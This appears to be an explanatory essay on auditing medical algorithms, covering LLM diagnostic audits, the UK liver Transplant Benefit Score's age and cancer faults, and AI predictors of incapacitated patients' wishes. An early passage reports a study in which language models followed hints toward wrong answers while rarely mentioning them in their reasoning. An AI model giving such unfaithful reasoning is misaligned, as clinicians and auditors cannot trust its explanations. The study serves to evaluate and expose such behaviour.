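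Agents built on language models, which give written explanations, were right in 86.1% to 91.7% of the same admissions, so choosing Decision2Care for its log could lower accuracy by as much as five percentage points. The log shows that the chest scan changed the probability, but not how the model turned the words of the report into 0.96. Bao and colleagues have not yet checked whether the model's confidence scores are well calibrated for the patients it would serve.

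A language model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), three models answering medical exam questions usually followed added hints that pointed to wrong answers, and two of them almost never mentioned the hints.

An audit that checks only the final answer can miss dangerous advice given along the way. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 real admissions to a Chinese cardiology department step by step, giving seven AI systems only the evidence available at each point. Among the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. Later decisions were no safer, even though the systems had more evidence by then.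 The share of potentially harmful decisions was 23% at admission and 29% at the last step before discharge. This comparison does not isolate the effect of added evidence, because the decisions also changed during the stay and discharging a patient carries its own risks.

No patient received this advice, and the figures depend on clinicians' judgments of potential harm. Those judgments took a lot of work. Annotators with clinical backgrounds made 4,116 ratings of 1,372 decisions from this hospital and two other sources. Clinicians often disagreed about harm, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. An AI judge could have covered every decision with little work, but it rated 50% of them potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the clinicians' standard.

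Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone corrects a system's first error. Telling the system only to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. But within two steps, the system made a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision in 30.2% of the cases with a full explanation and 19.7% of those without one. An auditor who stopped at the corrected error would miss these later decisions.

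Staff don't always stop harmful advice. Chen and colleagues cite a study of an AI system in African primary care, in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final clinical records.

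## The UK liver allocation score and its 28 inputs

Most of the audits described so far relied on past records or simulated patients. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score has ranked real patients for donated livers since 20 March 2018, and in that time doctors, patients and academics have found two serious faults in it. One arose from the target, and the other from how the developers handled data about two kinds of patient.

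### From four blood tests to 28 inputs

Until 2018, each donated liver went first to the transplant centre responsible for the area where the donor had died. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that doctors there chose the patient by estimated need. The doctors' guide was UKELD, a severity score that uses four blood measurements (bilirubin, creatinine, sodium and clotting). Patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the waiting list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that UKELD predicted outcomes for UK patients more accurately than MELD did.

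In November 2013 a working group began comparing other ways to offer livers, to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day patients joined the list. According to NHSBT, the group recommended a year later ranking patients by benefit.

The score uses 21 inputs about the patient and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes. The patient's inputs include age, type of liver disease, blood results, and whether the patient is in hospital or needs kidney support. Transplant centres must keep sending updated values, because an outdated blood result would put a patient in the wrong place on the list.

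The score ranks adults and larger children for livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria, after the most urgent patients have been considered. Livers from donors whose circulation has stopped still go to transplant centres, which choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Only 2,389 livers, equal to about 36% of that total, reached patients through offers based on the score.

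### How the calculation works

The score combines two survival models, one for life on the waiting list and one for life after a transplant with the liver on offer. Each model starts from a baseline curve $S_0(t)$, which gives a reference patient's chance of still being alive at time $t$. It then adjusts the curve for the patient's inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, using a weight $\beta$ for each:

$$S(t\mid x)=S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta_1x_1+\cdots+\beta_nx_n)}$$

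An exponent above 1 means the patient is at higher risk than the reference patient. For example, if the baseline chance is 0.8 and the exponent is 2, the patient's chance is 0.8² = 0.64.

The score is the area between the two curves over five years, which is the extra time the patient can expect to live within that period:

$$\text{TBS}=\int_0^{5}\bigl(S_{\text{transplant}}(t)-S_{\text{list}}(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

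The table gives invented figures for one patient's average chance of being alive during each year.

| Year | On the waiting list | With this liver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 92% |
| 3 | 30% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 88% |
| 5 | 10% | 85% |
| Expected years alive | 1.9 | 4.5 |

This patient's score is 4.5 − 1.9 = 2.6 years, or about 950 days. A liver from an older donor might lower the second total from 4.5 to 4.3 years, and the score to 2.4 years. The computer therefore recalculates every patient's score for each new donor. The first offer goes to the patient with the highest score among those with a compatible blood group and weight.

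### Deaths on the waiting list since 2018

Allen and colleagues, who helped develop the scheme, compared registry data from before the change with data from the first two years after it. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and patients lived longer from the day they joined. Survival after a transplant did not worsen, although a score that favours sicker patients could have led to more failed transplants.

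Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that before the change, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too sick for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Among adults joining in each year since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, though Covid-19 disrupted transplants during part of this period. Survival at 90 days and at one year after a transplant still shows no significant change.

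The UK began offering livers nationally on the same day it introduced the new score. Under the old system, a very sick patient at one centre could miss out on a liver that went to a healthier patient at another. National offering would have helped such patients under almost any sensible score. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suspect that deaths fell because of national offering, better estimates of need, or both.

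They doubt that predicting survival after a transplant helped much. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most groups can expect to live about 4.5 of those years, and a number that varies so little has little effect on the ranking. The score therefore ranks patients mainly by how soon they are likely to die without a transplant, as UKELD did, although its supporters had promoted it as a measure of benefit. Researchers would need to rank the same national list by UKELD and by the new score, then compare the resulting deaths, to find out what the 24 further inputs achieved.

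### Why a five-year limit disadvantaged younger patients

The next table compares two invented patients, first over the five years that the score counts and then over their whole lives.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next five, on the list | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Years alive in the next five, with a transplant | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| **Gain that the score counts** | **1.9** | **3.7** |
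| Total years alive, on the list | 3 | 0.7 |
| Total years alive, with a transplant | 33 | 13 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **30** | **12.3** |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as many years, but the older one gets the liver. More accurate five-year predictions would not change this, because the score counts only the first five years. The developers chose that period because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

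In 2024, researchers measured the effect using records of 1,808 patients from Scotland's transplant unit in Edinburgh, with synthetic data for some inputs. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the median UKELD was 56 in both groups. Nearly all the difference came from the waiting-list model, which predicted median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Predicted survival after a transplant differed by 26 days. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

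The Edinburgh figures support the complaint that younger patients had to be much sicker than older ones to get the same priority. The liver specialist Palak Trivedi told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were, but the figures suggest that some very sick younger patients could.

The score's treatment of age can also be defended. After 2018, livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups. That is a good result if the aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible, regardless of age. If the score instead counted whole lifetimes, the 30-year-old in the table would get the liver even though the 65-year-old is likely to die within a year. But one of the scheme's stated aims was to gain more years of life, and a five-year limit measures that poorly.

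In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that the limit would understate the benefit to younger patients, who also had to compete directly with all other adults. The limit was still in place after the score was revised in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues note that even in 2024, the developers listed it as a limitation without mentioning that it pushes younger patients down the list.

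### How cancer appeared to lengthen life

Transplant centres did not fully report tumour data until January 2009. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, explains that the developers therefore fitted two waiting-list models. One used 3,859 patients without cancer who joined the list from 2006 to 2012, and the other used 660 patients with liver cancer who joined from 2009 to 2012.

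*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) reported, according to Narayanan and colleagues, that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival lowers the score, and patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score in its first three years.

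An auditor could have read every weight in both models without noticing this. Suppose the baseline chance of surviving a year on the list is 70% in the model for patients without cancer and 92% in the model for patients with it. A man without cancer has blood results typical of the first group, so his exponent is 1 and his predicted chance is 70%. Doctors then find a tumour, which moves him to the second model. His blood results are much worse than is typical there, which doubles his risk, and his tumour is larger than average, which multiplies it by 1.5. His exponent is now 2 × 1.5 = 3, so his predicted chance rises to 0.92³, or 78%.

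The diagnosis has raised his predicted survival by eight percentage points, even though the weight on tumour size correctly lowers it. The problem is the gap between the two models' baselines, which is in neither list of weights. Anyone who runs the same patient through both models can see the problem immediately.

The real groups differed a great deal. Patients without cancer had a median bilirubin of 57 micromoles per litre, compared with 21 for patients with cancer, and 17% of them were in hospital when they joined the list, compared with 4% of patients with cancer. Doctors often list patients with cancer because of the tumour, while their livers still work fairly well. The models adjust for blood results and hospital stays, but patients with cancer may also have been healthier in ways that no input recorded.

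The baselines were unreliable. NHS Blood and Transplant found that they changed a great deal depending on which year's patients served as the reference. The original models used the earliest year for all new patients, so someone who joined the list in 2018 got a prediction for a patient from 2006, or from 2009 if they had cancer. The score needed predictions for five years, but few patients were still waiting after two, especially among those with cancer. Transplants also removed patients from the data when their risk was high, which made survival without a transplant look better than it was. The developers gave extra weight to some of the remaining patients to correct for this, but that made the estimates less certain.

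In July 2023, Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues defended the score in a letter, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Prasad and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also stressed in the letter that the new score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, an analysis of US data, offers some support. It found that patients without liver cancer were likely to gain more from a transplant because their livers worked less well.

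This defence could justify giving patients with cancer fewer livers on average, but it does not explain why a tumour should improve the outlook of a patient whose other results stay the same. If the two groups differed in ways the inputs missed, the predictions might still have been right for the patients actually on the list. To check this, an auditor would need to compare predicted and actual survival among patients with cancer, but there were few such patients to compare beyond two years.

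NHSBT noticed the effect through its monitoring before anyone published an explanation of its cause. Its committee saw how few offers went to patients with cancer, and in November 2019 the national Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a working group to examine the estimates. The working group compared 14 simulations and replaced the baselines with new curves, using other registries and clinical judgment. NHSBT updated the score in October 2022, almost three years after the decision to examine the estimates. The new curves may well be more realistic, but an outsider cannot fully check them against what happened to UK patients.

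### What patients and doctors could find out

When the scheme began, patients on the waiting list were due to receive a letter explaining it, according to PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced*. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts and often affects younger adults. The letter did not ensure that patients or their doctors understood the score.

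Narayanan and colleagues describe the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whom the *Financial Times* interviewed in 2023. Meredith discovered by accident that the score existed and would determine her place on the list. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand.

Meredith learned how the score treated younger patients from an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. Harrison was also one of the critics who reported the cancer fault. A patient can enter their details, change the age and see how the score changes. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that people can understand how a model behaves without understanding its formula. Meredith's case supports this, but the calculator could not show her that the five-year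 limit was the cause. She also depended on a tool that NHSBT had not built.

NHSBT had published a list of the inputs and, in a 2021 methods paper, hazard ratios, which show how much each input multiplies the risk of death. These are hard to interpret even for someone who knows what they mean. The score predicts shorter survival for older patients, yet in the original model for patients without cancer, the hazard ratio listed for age is 0.85, which taken alone would mean that older patients are less likely to die. Age must therefore also act through other terms. The paper warns against interpreting an input's main weight when the input also appears in an interaction.

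Seven patient organisations still found the weights unclear in April 2025. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), they asked for an independent review of the calculation and a clear public explanation of it. They warned that the lack of a clear explanation could damage patients' trust in their doctors.

Understanding the score would not have been enough to change a decision. Meredith found that her doctors could not override the score and that she had no way to appeal. The UK has had a National Appeals Panel for liver transplants since 2011, but it considers whether patients who do not meet the usual criteria may join the waiting list, not how the score ranks patients on the list.

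Doctors could still choose who received livers from donors whose circulation had stopped, which gave them one way around the score. In *NLOS*, its response to a later official review, the charity PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some patients with PSC. However, according to NHSBT's policy, these livers have about twice the usual risk of failure. A younger patient with a low score might have to accept a riskier liver to get one at all.

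### Which harms came from the number of inputs

The score disadvantaged younger patients because it predicted survival over only five years and used age as an input, not because its formula was long. A five-year score with only age and bilirubin would have the same fault. The waiting-list model used age to predict earlier deaths among older patients. Without age, two patients with the same blood results would score about the same, but the score would still ignore the extra decades the younger one could gain.

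The cancer fault had more to do with adding data, but the number of inputs was not the main cause. To use tumour size, tumour number and a blood marker for cancer, the developers needed records that covered fewer years and fewer patients, and they fitted a separate model to those records. A single model with one yes-or-no input for cancer would have lost the detail about tumours, but if it had also treated cancer as protective, any liver doctor could have seen this from the input's weight and objected.

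The long list of inputs caused some problems. Centres did not record kidney support or hospital stays on the registration form until September 2007, so these were missing for about 20% of patients in the original data. The developers used a program to estimate each missing value 21 times and kept the most common result, because running the model 21 times would have taken too much computing. When the working group re-examined the model for patients with cancer, only 10 of its 15 factors were statistically significant predictors. Some of the other five may have been useful but too weak to detect with 1,387 patients. Either way, each was another item for centres to collect and auditors to check.

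NHSBT did not choose every input by statistical tests alone. Being in hospital was a significant predictor among patients without cancer, and the 2022 update included it. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, NHSBT set its weight to zero.

Other problems came from how people ran the scheme. A short formula can also lack an appeal process and be run by staff who refuse to explain it. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that altered the number of patients in the ranking. NHSBT removed the change eight days later. The commenter who summarised the defenders' letter also objected that UKELD was itself a statistical rule, and accused Narayanan and colleagues of disliking the new one only because it had more variables. This accusation misses their main complaint, which is about the target.

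### The 2025 review and what may replace the score

NHSBT began a formal review in which patients, the public and medical staff could give their views. British Liver Trust explained in March 2025 that the review would decide whether to keep the scheme or change it, with a final report due by summer. The committee presented draft recommendations at two public webinars on 23 September. PSC Support's response to the draft, dated six days later, describes these proposals:

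- a simpler score based on need, with clinical factors beyond UKELD and possibly measures of quality of life
- no use of age as an unadjusted input
- extra points, on standard terms, for patients with certain diagnoses
- a tool for calculating a patient's score
- an immediate right to appeal against a patient's priority

Ranking by need would give up the aim of maximising benefit. The loss may be small, because predicted survival after a transplant barely affected the ranking. A need-based score would also be easier for a family to dispute, because it makes one prediction about the patient instead of comparing two. Removing unadjusted age should help younger patients, but the score would still not count the years they could gain after the first five. Narayanan and colleagues dislike this remedy, though they admit it may be easier to defend to non-experts. They also suggest collecting better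 data or adjusting the ranking so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair.

The proposal to measure quality of life would make the score more complex, but the case for it is strong. One patient with another bile duct disease told the patient organisations that constant itching had made it almost impossible to sleep and impossible to keep a job. Blood tests can miss this kind of suffering, so a shorter score that leaves it out would be easier to audit but less fair to the patients who endure it. PSC Support backs the measure but agrees with the committee that no validated tool exists for this purpose. Patients would also know that reporting a worse quality of life might bring them a liver sooner, and an auditor can verify a bilirubin result much more easily than a report of exhaustion.

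The extra points for certain diagnoses raise a similar but smaller problem. They add a rule for each diagnosis, but a patient can see the rule and argue about whether it applies. With a public calculator, patients could also check whether their doctors had entered the right information, and an appeal would let them challenge mistakes.

In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had completed its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had served on the working group behind the 2022 update and was one of the critics who reported the cancer fault. In September, PSC Support had complained that some changes to the scheme, agreed more than five years earlier, had still not happened, and had called for computer systems that could handle changes faster. In July 2026, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the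 United Kingdom* still described the Transplant Benefit Score as part of the current scheme.

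## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak for themselves

Researchers can compare the UK liver score's predictions with how long patients live. A prediction of what an unconscious patient would have wanted is much harder to check, because only the patient knows the answer and can't give it. Hospitals face this problem often. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to make a key decision when it arose.

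Funer and Hempeler set out three standards for surrogates, in order of priority. Surrogates should first follow any wish the patient expressed earlier, ideally in an advance directive, which contains instructions a person writes while still able to decide. Without such a wish, they should use substituted judgment, choosing what the patient would have chosen based on the patient's values, past decisions and remarks. If nobody knows anything about these, they should choose whatever would benefit the patient most. Most people never write a directive, and many directives are too vague to settle the decision at hand, so surrogates often have to rely on substituted judgment.

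*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a married woman of 26 whose cardiac arrest leaves her with severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She never wrote a directive, and her parents and husband are sharply divided over what she would choose.

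### How well relatives predict

To measure surrogates' accuracy, researchers describe imaginary illnesses to a person, ask which treatments that person would want, and ask a relative to predict the answers. Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which relatives were wrong about a third of the time. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, reports that surrogates, even close relatives, are right no more than about 68% of the time in most studies. Earp and colleagues report that when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, surrogates do only slightly better than chance, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. These estimates are compatible if relatives do well on easy questions, where nearly everyone would want the same thing, and badly on hard ones like S's.

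Relatives' own priorities may explain some of the mistakes. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compares what patients and their families considered important. Independence in daily life mattered to 88% of patients and 65% of relatives, while living longer mattered to 37% of patients and 52% of relatives. A relative who decided based on the family's priorities could easily approve treatment that the patient would refuse.

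A US survey from October 2026 found that people may also not follow a patient's wishes even when they know them. HealthDay (2026) reports that Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues asked 5,965 people to advise the surrogates of fictional older patients who were seriously ill. The table shows how often participants recommended life-sustaining treatment.

| What the patient's directive requested | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
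|---|---|---|
| No directive | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% |

Survey participants recommended life-sustaining treatment less than half the time even when a patient with dementia had asked for it in writing. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seem to contribute to such recommendations. The survey did not test how well anyone could predict a patient's wishes, and some participants may have thought the directive did not fit the situation. But it suggests that even a perfect predictor would not help every patient, because some surrogates would overrule it.

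Making these decisions can also harm surrogates. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites research in which a third of surrogates for intensive care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions. According to the paper, no method has reliably made surrogates more accurate or eased their burden.

### From public surveys to private messages

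Annette Rid and David Wendler published a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. They wanted to ask a large sample of the public about their age, education, religion, attitudes and experience of illness, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices, then apply these patterns to patients whose wishes nobody knew. It might predict that S would refuse further tube feeding, because most young women with similar backgrounds would.

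Rid and Wendler described three ways to use the prediction. Clinicians and relatives could treat it as one more thing to discuss, follow it unless the surrogate objected, or follow it unless there were compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values. The third option would make the prediction much harder for a family to overrule.

Camillo Lamanna and Lauren Byrne later proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would also use health records and social media activity. Records can show which treatments a patient accepted or refused, but those choices reflect the patient's circumstances as well as their wishes. Ahmad points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on these orders would learn the effects of mistrust along with patients' preferences.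 More records would not separate the two, just as more insurance data did not correct the model that used medical costs to measure need.

Earp and colleagues want to build a separate predictor for each patient. They would start with a language model trained on general text and fine-tune it (train it further) on text by or about the patient, which could include emails, blog posts, social media, browsing histories and medical records. Developers could give a source more weight by training the model on it more times. Staff could then ask the model what S would choose, how certain she would be, and how much she would want her family to be involved. It might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

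*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes these proposals as a race towards ever more personal predictors, driven by the hypothesis that more detailed data and AI will bring predictions closer to patients' true wishes. A family could also check some data sources more thoroughly than others.

| Data source | What it could reveal about S | What her family could check |
|---|---|---|
| Population survey | What people like her usually choose | Her personal details, and whether she was unlike most people in her group |
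| Health records | Treatments she accepted or refused | The entries, and perhaps her reasons at the time |
| Emails, posts and browsing history | Her fears, beliefs and attitude to risk | Individual messages, but not how they affected the prediction |
| Her answers to questions about treatment | Her choices in similar situations | The questions, answers and dates |
| Relatives' accounts | Conversations that nobody recorded | Whether the accounts agree |

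S's answers to questions about treatment would be among the most relevant sources and the easiest to check, so adding them could improve the prediction and make it easier to audit. Adding her browsing history would help much less with either.

### What richer data added in tests

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. The first model used demographic data, the second used information that health records are likely to contain, and the third used richer information about people's preferences. The researchers divided the data into five parts and tested each model on every part in turn, after training it on the other four. All three models predicted the participants'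 wishes better than the participants' partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

Two further findings suggest that the richer data added little. According to the podcast Code & Cure, age and sex predicted people's wishes better than personal values or medical history did. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* analyses 1,469 responses to the Swiss part of the same survey programme and reports that 65.2% of people wanted CPR, so predicting "yes" for everyone would be right about 65% of the time. If the demographic model did at least this well, the clinical and personal information added at most about five percentage points. This limit is rough because the two analyses used different samples and the 65.2% is weighted to represent the population.

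*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites the Swiss results as early support for its approach. But if age and sex were the strongest predictors, the results support Rid and Wendler's survey-based predictor more than a personalised one. Starke's models also learned from survey answers, so they provide no direct evidence about predictions from emails or social media.

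Another weakness of the survey answers as a guide to treatment is that only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old in Switzerland is very unlikely to survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, even with CPR. Respondents who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjustment for social, regional and health factors. A model that perfectly predicted people's answers would therefore reproduce choices that some of them might change after talking to a doctor. Its developers have to decide whether it should predict what patients said or what they would say if they understood the odds.

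Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Ahmad objects to this because wrongly withholding resuscitation is irreversible. If a hospital counts that mistake as four times as bad as wrongly resuscitating someone, as in the earlier ventilation example, following the more accurate predictor can do more harm than resuscitating everyone. Suppose 650 of 1,000 patients want resuscitation. A predictor with 70% accuracy that wrongly withholds it from 100 patients and wrongly gives it to 200 causes 100 × 4 + 200 = 600 units of harm. Resuscitating everyone is right for only 65% of patients but causes 350 units.

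In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much a model learns from a person's earlier choices. They created 50 synthetic patients based on real answers from people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 saw some of a patient's choices and predicted others.

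| Earlier choices shown to GPT-4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 28 | about 70% |

Going from five choices to ten raised accuracy by 11 points, while the next 18 choices added only about six. The six-point figure comes from separate experiments, however, and accuracy levelled off after ten choices in the experiment that varied their number. GPT-4 also did better when the treatments differed more clearly, so it was less helpful with close decisions. Newer models may learn more from the same choices, and real patients may be less consistent than synthetic ones.

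*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn people's moral views about who should receive a kidney. Showing a model 20 of a person's choices did little or nothing to improve its predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same examples was right 82% of the time when people had to choose a patient, and 76% when they could be undecided. The choices contained information that the language models failed to use, so giving a model more personal data does not guarantee that it will learn from them.

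In a small Singapore study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained a GPT-4o agent to represent them in five scenarios about CPR, ranging from a treatable infection to a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagreed. Participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, the most impressive figure so far. But they had set out their preferences at the start of each round, so the agent was mostly applying instructions they had just given it. Working out an unconscious patient's wishes from old emails would be much harder.

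Sim's participants still had good reason to want such a tool. Six could not name anyone they trusted to make decisions for them. Some imagined the agent as a legal proxy, or as an advocate that would learn their wishes over time and present them to relatives and doctors.

### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Critics of Rid and Wendler argue that using a correct prediction can still fail to respect the patient. If a patient would refuse tube feeding because of her religious beliefs, a model that predicts her refusal from her age and education leaves out her reasons. On a strict version of this view, surrogates should consider only the reasons and evidence that the patient would have considered.

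Earp and colleagues developed the personalised predictor partly to answer this objection, since S's own writing may contain her reasons. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox replied that a language model could not understand those reasons as someone who had shared her life could. Earp and colleagues responded that this depends on what "understand" means, and that people do not always form their preferences by reasoning. It may matter more to S's family whether they can see the reasons for themselves. If the model predicts refusal and gives no evidence, they cannot tell whether her faith affected the prediction.

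Funer and Hempeler raise a different problem, which better data cannot solve. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they argue that writing a directive is an act of self-determination as well as evidence of what someone wants. Similarly, a will determines who inherits a house, and even a very accurate prediction of what the owner would have written does not have the same authority. This is a strong reason to put directives ahead of predictions, but a weaker reason to reject a predictor when there is no directive, because the surrogate's guess is not the patient's act either.

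People may also care how others decide for them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% wanted a predictor to play a part if they lost capacity after a car accident, and 15.2% were opposed. Using a predictor for everyone would therefore go against the wishes of about one person in seven, even when it led to the right treatment.

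Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style to use the predictor while the person can still correct it. The model would draft a directive, which the person would then edit and approve. Approval would give the draft an authority that a prediction lacks, and later readers could check what the person had approved without understanding how the model wrote it. However, this would not help someone like S, who lost capacity before anyone asked her what she wanted.

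### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised predictor fails whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. If a patient wrote about life support in her emails, her family would do better to read them. If she did not, the model has to rely on patterns from other people's writing, which the personalised predictor was meant to avoid.

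The first half of the argument works well when the patient has left a few clear statements. Suppose S emailed a friend that she would never want tube feeding. Fine-tuning a model on her writing would mix that sentence with everything else she wrote and discard its date, recipient and any sign that she was joking. Her family could judge the original email better than an answer generated from it.

The argument is weaker when the evidence consists of many small clues. In a hypothetical example, 40% of patients would refuse a treatment, and S made 12 remarks, each 1.3 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse as from someone who would accept. One remark raises the chance that she would refuse from 40% to 46%. If the remarks are independent, all 12 multiply the odds by $1.3^{12}$, or about 23, and raise the chance to 94%. Relatives reading the remarks one by one could easily underestimate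 their combined weight, so a predictor could help.

But if S made all 12 remarks in the week after her grandmother's funeral, they may reflect a single mood, and the right estimate could be much closer to 46% than to 94%. A careful reader would notice this from the dates, which fine-tuning discards. Someone would also have to estimate the figure of 1.3 from other people's remarks and choices, so the prediction would still depend partly on the population. It could still be useful, since relatives also interpret a remark using their general knowledge of people.

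The second half of Marchegiani's argument is more worrying. A fine-tuned model will produce an answer in S's style even if she never wrote anything relevant, and her husband might think he recognises her in it. Marchegiani notes that no one can tell from the answer alone whether it came from her writing or from general patterns. A hospital could partly test this by asking the original model and the fine-tuned one the same question. If the answers matched, S's writing probably made little difference, but if they differed, the cause could still be something irrelevant, such as her taste in films.

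Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever, which would search S's messages and show relatives the relevant passages word for word. It would use vector search, which turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings have similar lists, and then finds the passages closest to the question. Each passage would appear with its date, source and context, sorted by whether it supports or opposes the treatment. The family and clinicians would decide together what the passages mean.

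This would give the family much more to check. They could notice that a remark was a joke, or that S wrote it before she had a child. But they could not see what the retriever had missed, and sorting passages into those for and against treatment already involves interpretation. Auditors could measure the omissions by asking volunteers to mark the relevant messages in their own accounts and counting how many the retriever misses. The retriever would also show relatives private messages that a prediction alone might not reveal.

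Reading the messages might also not make relatives more accurate, since other methods have had little success. A hospital might do better by combining the two approaches. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani replies that the researchers put each interview directly into the prompt, and that years of messages would not fit. Retrieval could help, because the prompt would need to hold only the retrieved passages. The family could then see the prediction alongside the evidence for it.

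### Testing predictions that patients cannot confirm

Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can know for certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Doctors cannot ask a patient who died after they withheld treatment, and the illness may have changed the wishes of a patient who recovers. They recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer questions about hypothetical illnesses, as researchers already do with surrogates. They also suggest studying people close to losing capacity, by comparing predictions from older data with wishes recorded shortly before capacity is lost.

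These tests allow a fair comparison between predictors and relatives, but people's wishes may change between the test and the decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. A model that treats outdated values as current makes what Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. Relatives' knowledge and directives can also be out of date, but a relative may remember a recent conversation, and a directive has a date on it.

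The wording of a question can also change a language model's answer. Earp and colleagues acknowledge this, note that wording affects people's answers too, and suggest combining the model's answers to several versions of the question. An auditor can test for the problem without knowing the patient's true wishes, by asking the model about the same treatment in different words. If its answer changes from yes to no, the family should not rely on either answer.

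Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* and Ahmad's October 2025 paper both report that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate. Ahmad was preparing to test models at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, using data on injuries, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographics. The eventual aim was to predict patients' preferences correctly about two thirds of the time. The main difficulty was that Ahmad could confirm a prediction only if the patient survived and was later able to answer.

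Testing only survivors could make a poor predictor look good. Suppose 60 of 100 patients want treatment and 40 do not. Doctors treat 50 of those who want it and 20 of those who do not. Half of the treated patients in each group recover, and all the untreated patients die. Of the 35 survivors, 25 wanted treatment. A model that always predicted that the patient wanted treatment would be right for 71% of survivors, above the two-thirds target, but for only 60% of all patients.

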